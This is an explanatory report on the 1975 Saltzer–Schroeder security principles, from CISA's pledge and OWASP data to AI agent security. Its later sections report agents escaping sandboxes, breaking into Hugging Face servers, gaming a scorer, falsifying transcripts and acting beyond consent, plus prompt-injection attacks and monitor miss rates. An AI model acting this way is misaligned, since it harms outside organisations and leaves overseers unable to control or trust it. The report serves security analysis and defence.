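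CISA's 2023 guidance asked manufacturers to ship products without default passwords and to provide security logs at no extra charge. When email was stolen from Microsoft's customers in 2023, the State Department spotted the intrusion partly because it paid for a more expensive tier of logging that many other customers lacked. Microsoft later made more of its logs available without the extra fee.

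CISA also advised software makers to put security ahead of compatibility, even if removing an unsafe old feature broke something for customers. It warned that each new security setting adds to the burden on users, and that ideally the safe choice would be built in, with no setting. Guidance rarely specifies, as CISA's does here, which should take priority when a security principle conflicts with a company's sales.

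### The pledge

The pledge was voluntary and had no legal force. Companies promised to work towards seven goals and to show measurable progress within a year. Three goals resemble 1975 principles:

- more use of multi-factor authentication (separation of privilege);
- fewer default passwords (fail-safe defaults);
- better evidence of intrusions for customers (compromise recording).

The other four goals concern how companies handle flaws. Signatories were to reduce whole types of vulnerability, get more customers to install updates, publish a policy for people who report flaws, and keep accurate public records of the flaws found. None of the seven goals covers a small trusted computing base or a check on every access, both of which are harder to measure in a year.

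Sixty-eight companies signed at the launch. Cybersecurity Dive later put the total at more than 250, and Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) counted about 300. Companies reported their own progress, mostly on their blogs, and their figures are hard to combine because each company chose what to measure.

Amazon and Google, which both signed at the start, published two of the clearer results. Amazon reported that more than 750,000 customers with root accounts, which control everything in an Amazon cloud account, turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. Google reported that memory errors such as buffer overflows fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in languages that prevent such errors.

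Neither result is good evidence that the pledge worked. Amazon had announced its requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, and Google had been moving away from unsafe languages for years. Companies that were already improving had the most reason to sign. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, using the same measurements.

### CISA after 2025

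Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the programme's leaders, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving CISA, weeks before the first signatories' year was up. According to CyberScoop, neither gave a reason, and Lord said he would keep contributing to Secure by Design after a short break. One person told Cybersecurity Dive that the programme could still succeed without Lord, but that it would be much harder.

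CISA was shrinking too. SC Media's *Massive CISA cuts detailed in new budget proposal* reported that the administration's proposed fiscal 2026 budget would cut $495 million and 1,083 positions, including more than 100 in the division that works with outside organisations. Nicholas Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the agency remained highly functional, according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*. Members of both parties in Congress and people in industry took a different view, according to Whittaker (2026) in *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts*. By then CISA had lost about a third of its staff.

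CSC 2.0 (2025), which tracks the recommendations of a cybersecurity commission set up by Congress, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations once fully implemented had lost that status. It listed the lack of stable leadership at CISA among the causes of lost momentum. The withdrawal of the software attestation rule in January 2026 removed another source of pressure on American software makers. The pledge depended on CISA following up with companies about their progress, and by 2026 the agency had fewer people to do it.

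### Access control in OWASP's figures

OWASP's Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, is the best available link between guidance and results. OWASP (2025) compiled the latest edition from test data on more than 2.8 million applications, contributed by security companies, and a survey of practitioners. Broken access control ranked first, as it had in 2021. The category includes bypassing access checks and, as CPO Magazine notes, failing to "deny by default".

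| Rank in 2025 | Category | Closest 1975 principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | Complete mediation, fail-safe defaults, least privilege |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | Fail-safe defaults, psychological acceptability |
| 9 | Security logging and alerting failures | Compromise recording |
| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions, including "failing open" | Fail-safe defaults |

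OWASP reports that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in its top category, broken access control. Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* highlights another OWASP figure, that 100% of the applications had some form of broken access control. The two figures can't both be the share of applications with at least one weakness. The 3.73% may be an average over the 40 weaknesses taken one at a time, in which case about 78% of applications would have at least one if the weaknesses occurred independently. The 100% may be a garbled version of the share of applications *tested for* the problem, which was 94% in OWASP's 2021 edition.

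In 2021 broken access control covered 34 weaknesses, but its average was 3.81%, almost the same as in 2025. Least privilege had been in official and community guidance throughout, so repeating the principle for twenty years has not been enough to make violations rare. The guidance may still have helped, because nobody knows how many of the developers had read it or how much worse their applications would have been without it.

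OWASP first published its guide for developers in 2002 and later admitted that the guide "never really took off with the intended audience". OWASP's older page on principles warned that telling a developer to "fail securely" means little until someone applies the advice to a particular problem.

Some risks have become less prominent where developers' tools provide protection. Injection, in which an attacker hides commands in input such as text typed into a search box, ranked first in the OWASP Top 10 in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Many programming frameworks now separate commands from input automatically, which probably explains part of the fall, though a lower rank can also mean that other problems grew. OWASP thinks standard frameworks are also reducing login failures. Frameworks can't supply access rules as easily, because they can check every request but have no built-in way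 to determine which of a clinic's staff should see which patient's records.

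## Expert reassessments of the 1975 list

The committees that wrote these lists seldom explained why they kept one principle and dropped another. Several people who have taught from the 1975 list or built systems with it have explained their own choices, and they disagree about nearly every principle.

The fullest review is by Smith (2012), in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. He examined twelve textbooks while looking for one for an introductory course. Nearly all taught least privilege, usually under that name. Most had no list of principles, even those with "principles" in the title, and the few that discussed specific design principles mostly relied on the 1975 list.

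The twelve books in Smith's sample represent only nine sets of authors, since William Stallings wrote or co-wrote three of them and Matt Bishop wrote two. Smith names the books in the longer version on his website.

### Lists that failed

In 1991 the US National Research Council recommended drafting a standard set of security principles, and several bodies tried. The OECD published a list in 1992 that included ethics and democracy. NIST advised in its 1995 handbook that computer security "should be cost-effective". An international group borrowed the idea of "generally accepted" principles from accountancy and issued versions of them between 1996 and 1999, then apparently ran out of money. Another association tried to revive the effort in 2003 with cosmetic changes, but also failed.

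These lists addressed managers, and principles such as "democracy" do not help a programmer decide which files a print service may read. NIST's later list of 33 engineering principles was more technical, but some of its advice did not fit every organisation. Smith cites the rule that public systems should be isolated from "mission critical" ones, which a company that relies on internet sales cannot follow.

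### Smith's verdicts

In the magazine, Smith wrote that five of the 1975 principles "still thrive": least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. The conclusion of the website version lists only open design, least privilege and separation of privilege. He found that fail-safe defaults survived mainly under the name "deny by default". He thought people now practised least common mechanism "by default, not intention", because computers had become cheap enough that people who distrusted each other no longer had to share one.

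This last reason is much weaker now because many companies rent computing instead of buying it, and cloud providers run different customers' programs on the same hardware, where Spectre can leak data between them.

He gave a different reason for each of the three principles that he no longer considered central:

- **Economy of mechanism.** There is "no real market for simplicity". A company sells new features to pay for the next version, and each feature adds complexity. Free software goes through much the same cycle.
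- **Complete mediation.** It is "sensible but obsolete", because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each make part of a decision and none of them knows enough to make all of it.
- **Psychological acceptability.** People are at most resigned to passwords. The windows for setting file permissions show low-level switches, and it takes an expert to work out what a change will do to a particular user's access.

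Smith blames a lack of buyers for the loss of simplicity, and Lipner blames the same thing for the failure of the Orange Book's high classes.

He thought experience had since resolved the doubts about work factor and compromise recording. Work factor is the reason for longer passwords and encryption keys, and logging had become essential to every secure system. But he warned that the effort different attacks require is hard to compare. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server both rely on trial and error but take very different amounts of work.

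### Saltzer's own revision

Saltzer had revised the list three years earlier in a textbook with Frans Kaashoek. By Smith's count, the book has 16 general design principles and six for security. The security principles include complete mediation and economy of mechanism, which Smith left out of his own textbook. Separation of privilege, which Smith thought was thriving, is not among the principles he lists as carried over from 1975 into the book.

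Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, also broadened the 1975 rule of complete mediation from checking authority to checking "authenticity, integrity, and authorization" for every requested action. The system must therefore also establish who sent the request and whether anyone altered it on the way. This suits a network, where a request may pass through many machines before it arrives.

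Saltzer and Kaashoek added "minimize secrets", explaining that secrets "probably won't remain secret for long". Smith liked the idea but thought readers could misunderstand it, since a designer wants few secrets but also wants each one to be hard to guess. He mentioned a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed keys, which he called a management nightmare.

Two other changes lowered the standard. Under "adopt sweeping simplifications", the designer accepts that the whole system will be complex and looks for large simplifications within it. "Least astonishment" replaced psychological acceptability and is easier to satisfy, because a password may be a nuisance but no longer surprises users.

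Saltzer and Kaashoek's book no longer lists work factor and compromise recording, the two doubtful principles of 1975, as named principles. However, Saltzer and Kaashoek kept compromise recording in substance, since they still required audit trails to help catch insiders and successful intruders. Their distrust of work factor seems to have lasted. One of the book's accounts of real failures is headed "Technology Defeats Economic Barriers", and the titles beneath it describe an attack that was once too expensive but later became affordable.

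### Neumann and the CHERI processor

Peter Neumann of SRI, who had worked on Multics and on the Provably Secure Operating System, kept all ten principles. In *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles* (2017), he called them "all still relevant today" and matched each one to CHERI, a processor design he was helping to develop.

On an ordinary processor, a program refers to memory by a number, and a bug can turn that number into the address of something else. CHERI lets programs use capabilities instead, like the tokens in seL4 but enforced by the hardware. Each capability permits particular uses of a particular stretch of memory. A program can give up some of a capability's rights but cannot add any, and the capability stops working if the program tampers with it. The processor checks every use, so it stops a program at the point where it runs past the end of a buffer.

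Neumann added two principles. One, also in Saltzer and Kaashoek's book, is to minimise what has to be trustworthy. The other, which his colleague Robert Watson suggested, is intentional use, which requires a program that holds several rights to specify which one it is using. In both the Multics kernel flaw and the Chrome sandbox escape of 2025, a privileged program used its own rights on behalf of a less privileged one, a mistake that intentional use addresses.

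Neumann was also franker than most about how the principles conflict. Single sign-on, where one login opens many systems, is easy to use but works against complete mediation and separation of privilege. An all-powerful administrator account is a simple mechanism that violates least privilege. He warned that simplicity, one of the most cited of the ten principles, can be very misleading for critical systems, because making a system fault-tolerant can roughly double its size. He advised managing complexity and avoiding only unnecessary complexity.

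The table compares the three reassessments. The first column follows Smith's account of the textbook.

| Principle of 1975 | Saltzer and Kaashoek | Smith | Neumann, on CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Kept | Left behind | Used |
| Fail-safe defaults | Kept | Thrives | Used |
| Complete mediation | Kept and widened | Obsolete | Used |
| Open design | Kept | Thrives | Used |
| Separation of privilege | Not listed | Thrives | Used |
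| Least privilege | Kept | Thrives | Used |
| Least common mechanism | Kept | Thrives, unintentionally | Used, but not against covert channels |
| Psychological acceptability | Restated | Honoured in the breach | Not a design driver |
| Work factor | Dropped | Embraced | Used |
| Compromise recording | Dropped by name | Embraced | By-product |

Neumann was judging his own project, and he acknowledged that the designers had followed some principles "serendipitously". The match therefore shows that the list can describe a good design, but not that the designers got there by following it. The exception for covert channels also matters more than it seemed to in March 2017, ten months before Spectre became public.

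### Is complete mediation obsolete?

Zero trust undermines Smith's reasoning more than his description of practice. His main example was a company that wants to block malicious email, where no single device can tell whether a message hides a virus. That example concerns content, whereas the 1975 principle concerns authority, such as whether a person may open a file, which a system can decide without recognising viruses. The principle also requires a check on every access, but not a single checkpoint.

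In the same article, Smith also warned that ignoring permission changes after a file is open poses "major risks", especially in long-running programs spread over many machines. Zero trust later addressed this danger.

Others still treat the principle as current. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a set of university course notes, calls it "the core of access control today". *The Security Feature Location Problem* (2026) lists it with least privilege among the principles that guide secure code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) requires a trusted component to intercept and check every request that crosses the security boundary.

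Smith's verdict holds up better as a description of what organisations do. Zero trust systems often check once per session, and broken access control still topped OWASP's list in 2025. Neumann called complete mediation vital but hard to achieve without hardware support. David Wagner's lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, show why. An early version of Java relied on about 70 separate calls to its access checker. If programmers forget one call in a hundred, the chance that all 70 are in place is 49%. CHERI and SELinux avoid this by putting the check where a program cannot skip it.

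### Can people apply the list?

Adam Shostack tried to keep the principles in Microsoft's developer training around 2008, but lost the argument. As he recalls in *Security Principles in 2023* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2023), his colleagues said that the principles were imprecise, hard to evaluate and almost never came up when engineers discussed a design. He had no good answer, except that dropping them would invite criticism.

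After teaching thousands of developers, Shostack came to think that the principles are harder to learn than threat modelling, in which a team works through what could go wrong with a particular design. One expert might say that running a program from an ordinary account instead of an administrator's satisfies least privilege, while another might also demand a sandbox or that the program be divided further. Shostack thinks the list suits senior engineers, who can compare several possible designs, and fits a college course better than a two-day training.

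Shostack ranked least common mechanism as the principle that had fared worst, because it seems to lead people to rewrite software they should share, and least privilege as second worst, because "privilege" is a hard concept. Smith had counted both among the surviving principles, but he asked which principles people still repeat, while Shostack asked which ones help people build something.

Wagner's slides add privacy, layered defence, the cost of security, and the idea that "good enough" protection is enough, all of which the 1975 list left out. They also add ease of use and winning users' cooperation, although psychological acceptability covers much of that. The slides suggest that a $10,000 firewall is a bad way to protect $1,000 worth of secrets, which none of the ten principles states directly. Work factor compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources, but not the price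 of a protection with the value of what it protects.

Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024), in *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030*, applied the list to AI-written code. They asked ChatGPT five times for code that stores a password securely and scored the results against published criteria, where six points out of eight meant best industry practice. The average score was three. It rose to five when they included the criteria in the request, and one answer scored eight.

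The researchers then asked ChatGPT to judge its code by the 1975 principles. It counted complete mediation as satisfied because all the functions went through one password library, but that has nothing to do with checking each access, as the principle requires. The researchers also stretched economy of mechanism by crediting ChatGPT with it for having a simple interface, although the principle is about protection code small enough to inspect.

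These scores are out of date, since two years later AI agents were writing the proof of an operating system kernel. The researchers concluded that the principles need reworking for new threats such as poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data. They proposed training models on code that people had checked against the 1975 list, but did not write a new list.

### Both sides quote the principles

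The list has also become a way to argue about policy. Client-side scanning is software on a phone or computer that searches its owner's files for illegal material, such as images of child abuse, and reports what it finds. Some police and intelligence agencies favour it because encryption hides messages from them in transit. Abelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, argued that it conflicts with six of the eight main principles:

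- It adds the people who supply the list of banned images to the trusted computing base (economy of mechanism).
- The software maker, the operator and the list's curator must all behave, and any one of them can break the system (separation of privilege).
- One flaw could affect every user (least common mechanism).
- A scanner in the operating system could reach everything on the device (least privilege).
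- The images must stay secret, so outsiders can't check what the scanner looks for (open design).
- It puts a "spy" in a device that people thought was theirs alone (psychological acceptability).

An earlier version, *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), introduces eight principles but lists seven, leaving out complete mediation.

Apple had used one of the same principles, separation of privilege, to defend its scanning plan in August 2021. It would search only for images that child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied, and a human reviewer would see nothing until a device had 30 matches. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple could abandon the two-jurisdiction rule under pressure. They added that two governments could collude, and asked what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

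Some of their objections would apply to almost any operating system. A phone's encryption software is also complicated, and a flaw in it could also affect every user. They anticipated this and answered that encryption serves the device's owner while scanning works against the owner. Their case rests mainly on this distinction, which is not one of the ten principles. The principles help to describe how a scanner could fail, but they don't settle disagreements about whom a phone should serve.

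Practical attacks may have influenced Apple as much as the argument from principles did. Researchers recovered Apple's image-matching function from existing phones, and within 48 hours of the function's publication, people had made harmless images that matched others. Apple then delayed the plan.

### What expert judgement is worth

Smith's evidence partly reflects what teachers teach. For his textbook, he chose principles that were memorable, preferably familiar phrases and that reflected current practice. The book also had to cover a 1994 government training standard, which already included least privilege and separation of duties. Students learn those phrases and some later write textbooks, so a principle can stay in textbooks because it is well known.

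In *Don't forget your classics*, Patnaik, Dwyer and colleagues (2021) traced the advice given to designers of security interfaces for programmers. They began with 13 papers and followed their citations to 65 papers containing 883 recommendations, many of which descended from the 1975 list. Researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the recommendations empirically. Following citations backwards favours old, much-cited works, so the study is better evidence of the list's influence than of its merit.

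The experts are also a small group. Saltzer revised his own list, and Neumann, who had worked on Multics with him, was among the critics of scanning. Their agreement that complete mediation matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be. Shostack's account is stronger evidence than its length suggests, because he reports his colleagues' case against principles that he wanted to keep.

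In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (October 2026) tried to give the principle of open design a firmer basis. They observed that the case for it rested on decades of experience, without rigorous theory or data. They modelled hackers as players in a game, in which each chooses a system to examine and the first to find a flaw either reports it or exploits it. Finding a flaw is usually worth more to a criminal than to an honest researcher, and a closed system is harder to examine than an open one.

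Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher, and examining the closed system costs 3. Only the criminal has a reason to look. Park and Park proved that when there are enough hackers, and at least some honest ones can examine an open system at no cost, a criminal is more likely to be first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The result may not hold if examining an open system costs everyone a little, although they expect it to hold in practice. It also assumes that criminals and researchers are equally skilled, which nobody has measured.

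## AI developers: incident reports, products and published commitments

The 1975 principles depend on someone deciding in advance what a program is for, so that an administrator can work out which rights it needs. An AI agent chooses its next step as it works, and its task may change with each user request.

An agent combines a language model, a program trained to produce text, with ordinary software that carries out what the model writes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. The model plans the work and picks each step. It can call functions, known as tools, to do things like read a file, run a command or send an email. Some agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next. Developers often run an agent's commands in a sandbox, as Chrome does with web pages, to limit which files the commands can reach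 and whether they can use the network.

Much of the research on attacking agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The Multics hardware blocked data from being executed as a program, but a language model has no such barrier. It receives its user's instructions and the text of the page in a single stream, and it may follow the instructions hidden in the page.

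### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven attacks and sorts the failures under five headings. Least privilege and complete mediation come from the 1975 list. Tamper resistance is one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Secure information flow means keeping sensitive data out of places where it doesn't belong, which was the purpose of the Orange Book's labels. The "human weak link" covers people who approve or configure something they don't understand, and is close to psychological acceptability.

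All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, so the table lists only the other principles. The third column follows the researchers' written descriptions, which differ from their own summary table on three attacks.

| Attack | What the agent did | Other principles broken | Summary table, if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation | |
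| Devin, exposed ports | Opened its files to the internet | Least privilege | |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | Saved an attacker's instructions and leaked later chats | Tamper resistance, least privilege | Tamper resistance only |
| Amp | Changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance | |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script that stole the user's login | Complete mediation | |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Printed hidden codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation | |
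| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details to an attacker's page | None | Human weak link |
| Devin, secret leaks | Sent stored keys to an attacker | Least privilege | |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | Leaked keys after reading a doctored work ticket | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance | Least privilege only |
| Claude Code | Sent keys out through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege | |
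| AI ClickFix | Pasted an attacker's command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link | |

Seven attacks broke least privilege and four broke complete mediation according to the descriptions, but the summary table lists six and three. The longer list seems right for Cursor, because the attack worked only after a developer had turned off the approval step.

The counts can't show how common each failure is. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published ten of the eleven attacks, and his website is among the paper's affiliations, so the sample reflects what one skilled person chose to look for. It is better evidence of how the failures happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a list of commands it could run without asking. Anything not on the list needed approval, which is a fail-safe default, but someone had listed a network command without noticing that it could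 send data out. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit the file that held its own permissions, so its guard was not tamper-proof.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their own account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

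The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could install software from OpenAI's self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a package library made by JFrog. Many of them used the same credential to log in.

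The trouble had started in May, during training. An agent whose task required a file it couldn't reach left a note in Artifactory asking for it, and other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch things from the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

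Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day, and later used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get past the network controls. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories.

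Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its systems.

| Principle | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The network controls stopped agents' direct requests, but Artifactory made requests for them | Two separate layers of network limits, which also cover indirect routes |
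| Least common mechanism | Agents in separate sandboxes shared one Artifactory | Removed Artifactory from this environment; isolates or replaces other shared services |
| Least privilege | Access meant for installing packages was enough to leave messages | Allows only tightly controlled destinations |
| Compromise recording | Early warnings reached staff, who let the test continue | Monitors agents' written reasoning and expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

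Of the 1975 principles, least common mechanism best fits the message-board failure, but it isn't one of the five headings in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which classifies the failure under information flow. METR explains that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory's makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating through it. The message board therefore didn't depend on a flaw. A separate copy of Artifactory for each run would have prevented this, but would have required more infrastructure.

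Ordinary lapses elsewhere helped the agents, who found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and used a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and METR estimates that 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers online, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

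The accounts also differ on whether the records can be trusted. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate log, much as Unix administrators send copies of their logs to a second machine. METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publishing and did not try to check it. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they described those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their text.

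OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and in June staff received a correct alert but let the run continue. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in Codex, its coding product. In early experiments, this cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Tests of dangerous abilities will often have to run without such measures, so containment will depend on the sandbox.

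Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organisations, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the internet was in fact available, so these agents did not have to break out of the test environment to reach it.

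### What comes switched on

Coding agents mostly began by asking permission. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Windows Vista users had approved 89% of that system's permission requests.

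Anthropic responded with a sandbox built on protections that come with macOS and Linux. Inside it, the agent can change files only in its working folder and has no network access by default, so it seldom needs to ask for permission, and requests fell by 84%. Anthropic published the sandbox's source code, in keeping with open design, but gave no figure showing whether users considered the remaining requests more carefully.

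Anthropic's other answer was auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks each action. By the company's figures, it blocks 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If the misses are independent, an agent that tries ten such actions has an 84% chance of getting at least one through.

According to Willison, Anthropic had made auto mode the default by late August 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the sandbox is optional. A user who changes no settings therefore gets auto mode, which works most of the time, but not the sandbox, which sets firm limits. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer to use inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

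Willison also describes an attack by Rehberger that succeeded against auto mode about 80% of the time, by Rehberger's count. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. By default, Codex asked the user and kept its automatic reviewer off. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

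Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes treated the user's request as implied consent, and it created an email draft on that basis. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, users could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session. Both are failures of psychological acceptability, because the settings lead people to expect control they don't have. Michael and Roesner could observe only the agents' behavior, not their code, and the products may have changed since.

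### Protections loosened, and models held back

Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No program outside it could make exceptions for the agent. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside and kept only code execution inside. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can reach.

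Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and broke when the machine was updated. Users and administrators now have to decide which connectors to trust, as they do with any program they install.

Strong isolation also had a drawback for some customers, because the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers had no access to activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

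Some of the failures Anthropic reports were in the checks themselves. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run commands before the question appeared. In another case, Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product needs it. An attacker's hidden instructions got Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", since the standard isolation software had held in all its products but its own additions had failed.

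The access Anthropic now gives its own agents shows most clearly how far the balance has moved. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic's developers are more productive for it.

Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old OpenBSD flaw, because of the damage it might do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it, and kept ExploitGym disabled. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so the halt delayed research rather than a product. After the same kind of activity knocked out OpenAI's own package library in early July, the tests had resumed within three days.

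### Model weights, auditors and published advice

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers apply the two-key rule to weights in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise stronger safeguards as models become more capable. When Anthropic adopted a higher level of protection in May 2025, its list of more than 100 security controls included two-person approval for access to weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends stronger protection for weights as a model's abilities increase, using a scale from RAND, where Ware had worked. After the July incident, OpenAI moved copies of its research model into restricted storage.

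Anthropic's measures in 2025 also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This revives the work factor in a form that engineers can calculate:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

If a model takes up one terabyte and outbound traffic is limited to one megabyte a second, a thief needs about eleven and a half days to copy it, which gives the defenders time to notice. A thief who finds a route that bypasses the limit needs much less time, so this protection still depends on complete mediation.

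The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, contains voluntary commitments to organisational measures. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord came eight months after the government dropped its requirement for signed statements from software producers. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors are a stronger check than the blog posts in which companies reported on CISA's pledge, but for the first month they will have no common standard to apply.

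OWASP's advice on agents is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles than its advice on ordinary software was. Its 2025 list of risks in applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", meaning a system has more functions, rights or independence than it needs. Its remedies include complete mediation, and it tells developers to let the system that receives a request, not the model, decide whether to allow it. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for agents, which adds "least agency", meaning developers should also limit how much an agent may do on its own.

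NIST has a project on identifying agents and authorising their actions. Its February 2026 concept paper asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates two questions that developers often merge. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach something, and a second control must determine what the agent may do there. CoSAI's example is a gym's agent whose developers had limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on.

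### Should anyone trust the model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mainly proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that might do anything. A reference monitor outside the model would check each action against a policy and block those the policy forbids. The check would work the same way whether an attacker has tricked the model, the model has made a mistake, or its training has left it with aims nobody intended.

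Training models to resist attacks helps, but a determined attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark a single prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Training helps least when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise, a tester emailed an Anthropic employee harmless-looking instructions to paste into Claude Code, including a hidden request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from its own user, they did not look like an attack, and only a limit on file access or network traffic would have stopped it.

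Nobody can state precisely what a language model guarantees. Encryption can also fail by chance, but cryptographers can calculate that chance if they assume that a certain mathematical problem is hard. There is no such assumption for a language model. Using a second model to guard the first doesn't solve this. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that if a guard is right 99% of the time, attackers will look for the other 1%.

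The reply is to keep the model out of the trusted computing base, so that security doesn't depend on any assumption about it. This answers the objection for enforcing the policy but not for writing it. Suppose a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write comments but may need to read linked pages. Somebody has to turn each request into exact rules. Users won't do it by hand, and if a model does it, security depends on a model again. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsolved.

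Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with an exact mathematical meaning, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. None fully had all three. None had proved its enforcement code correct either, although that code is a small part of an agent and people have managed to verify small programs.

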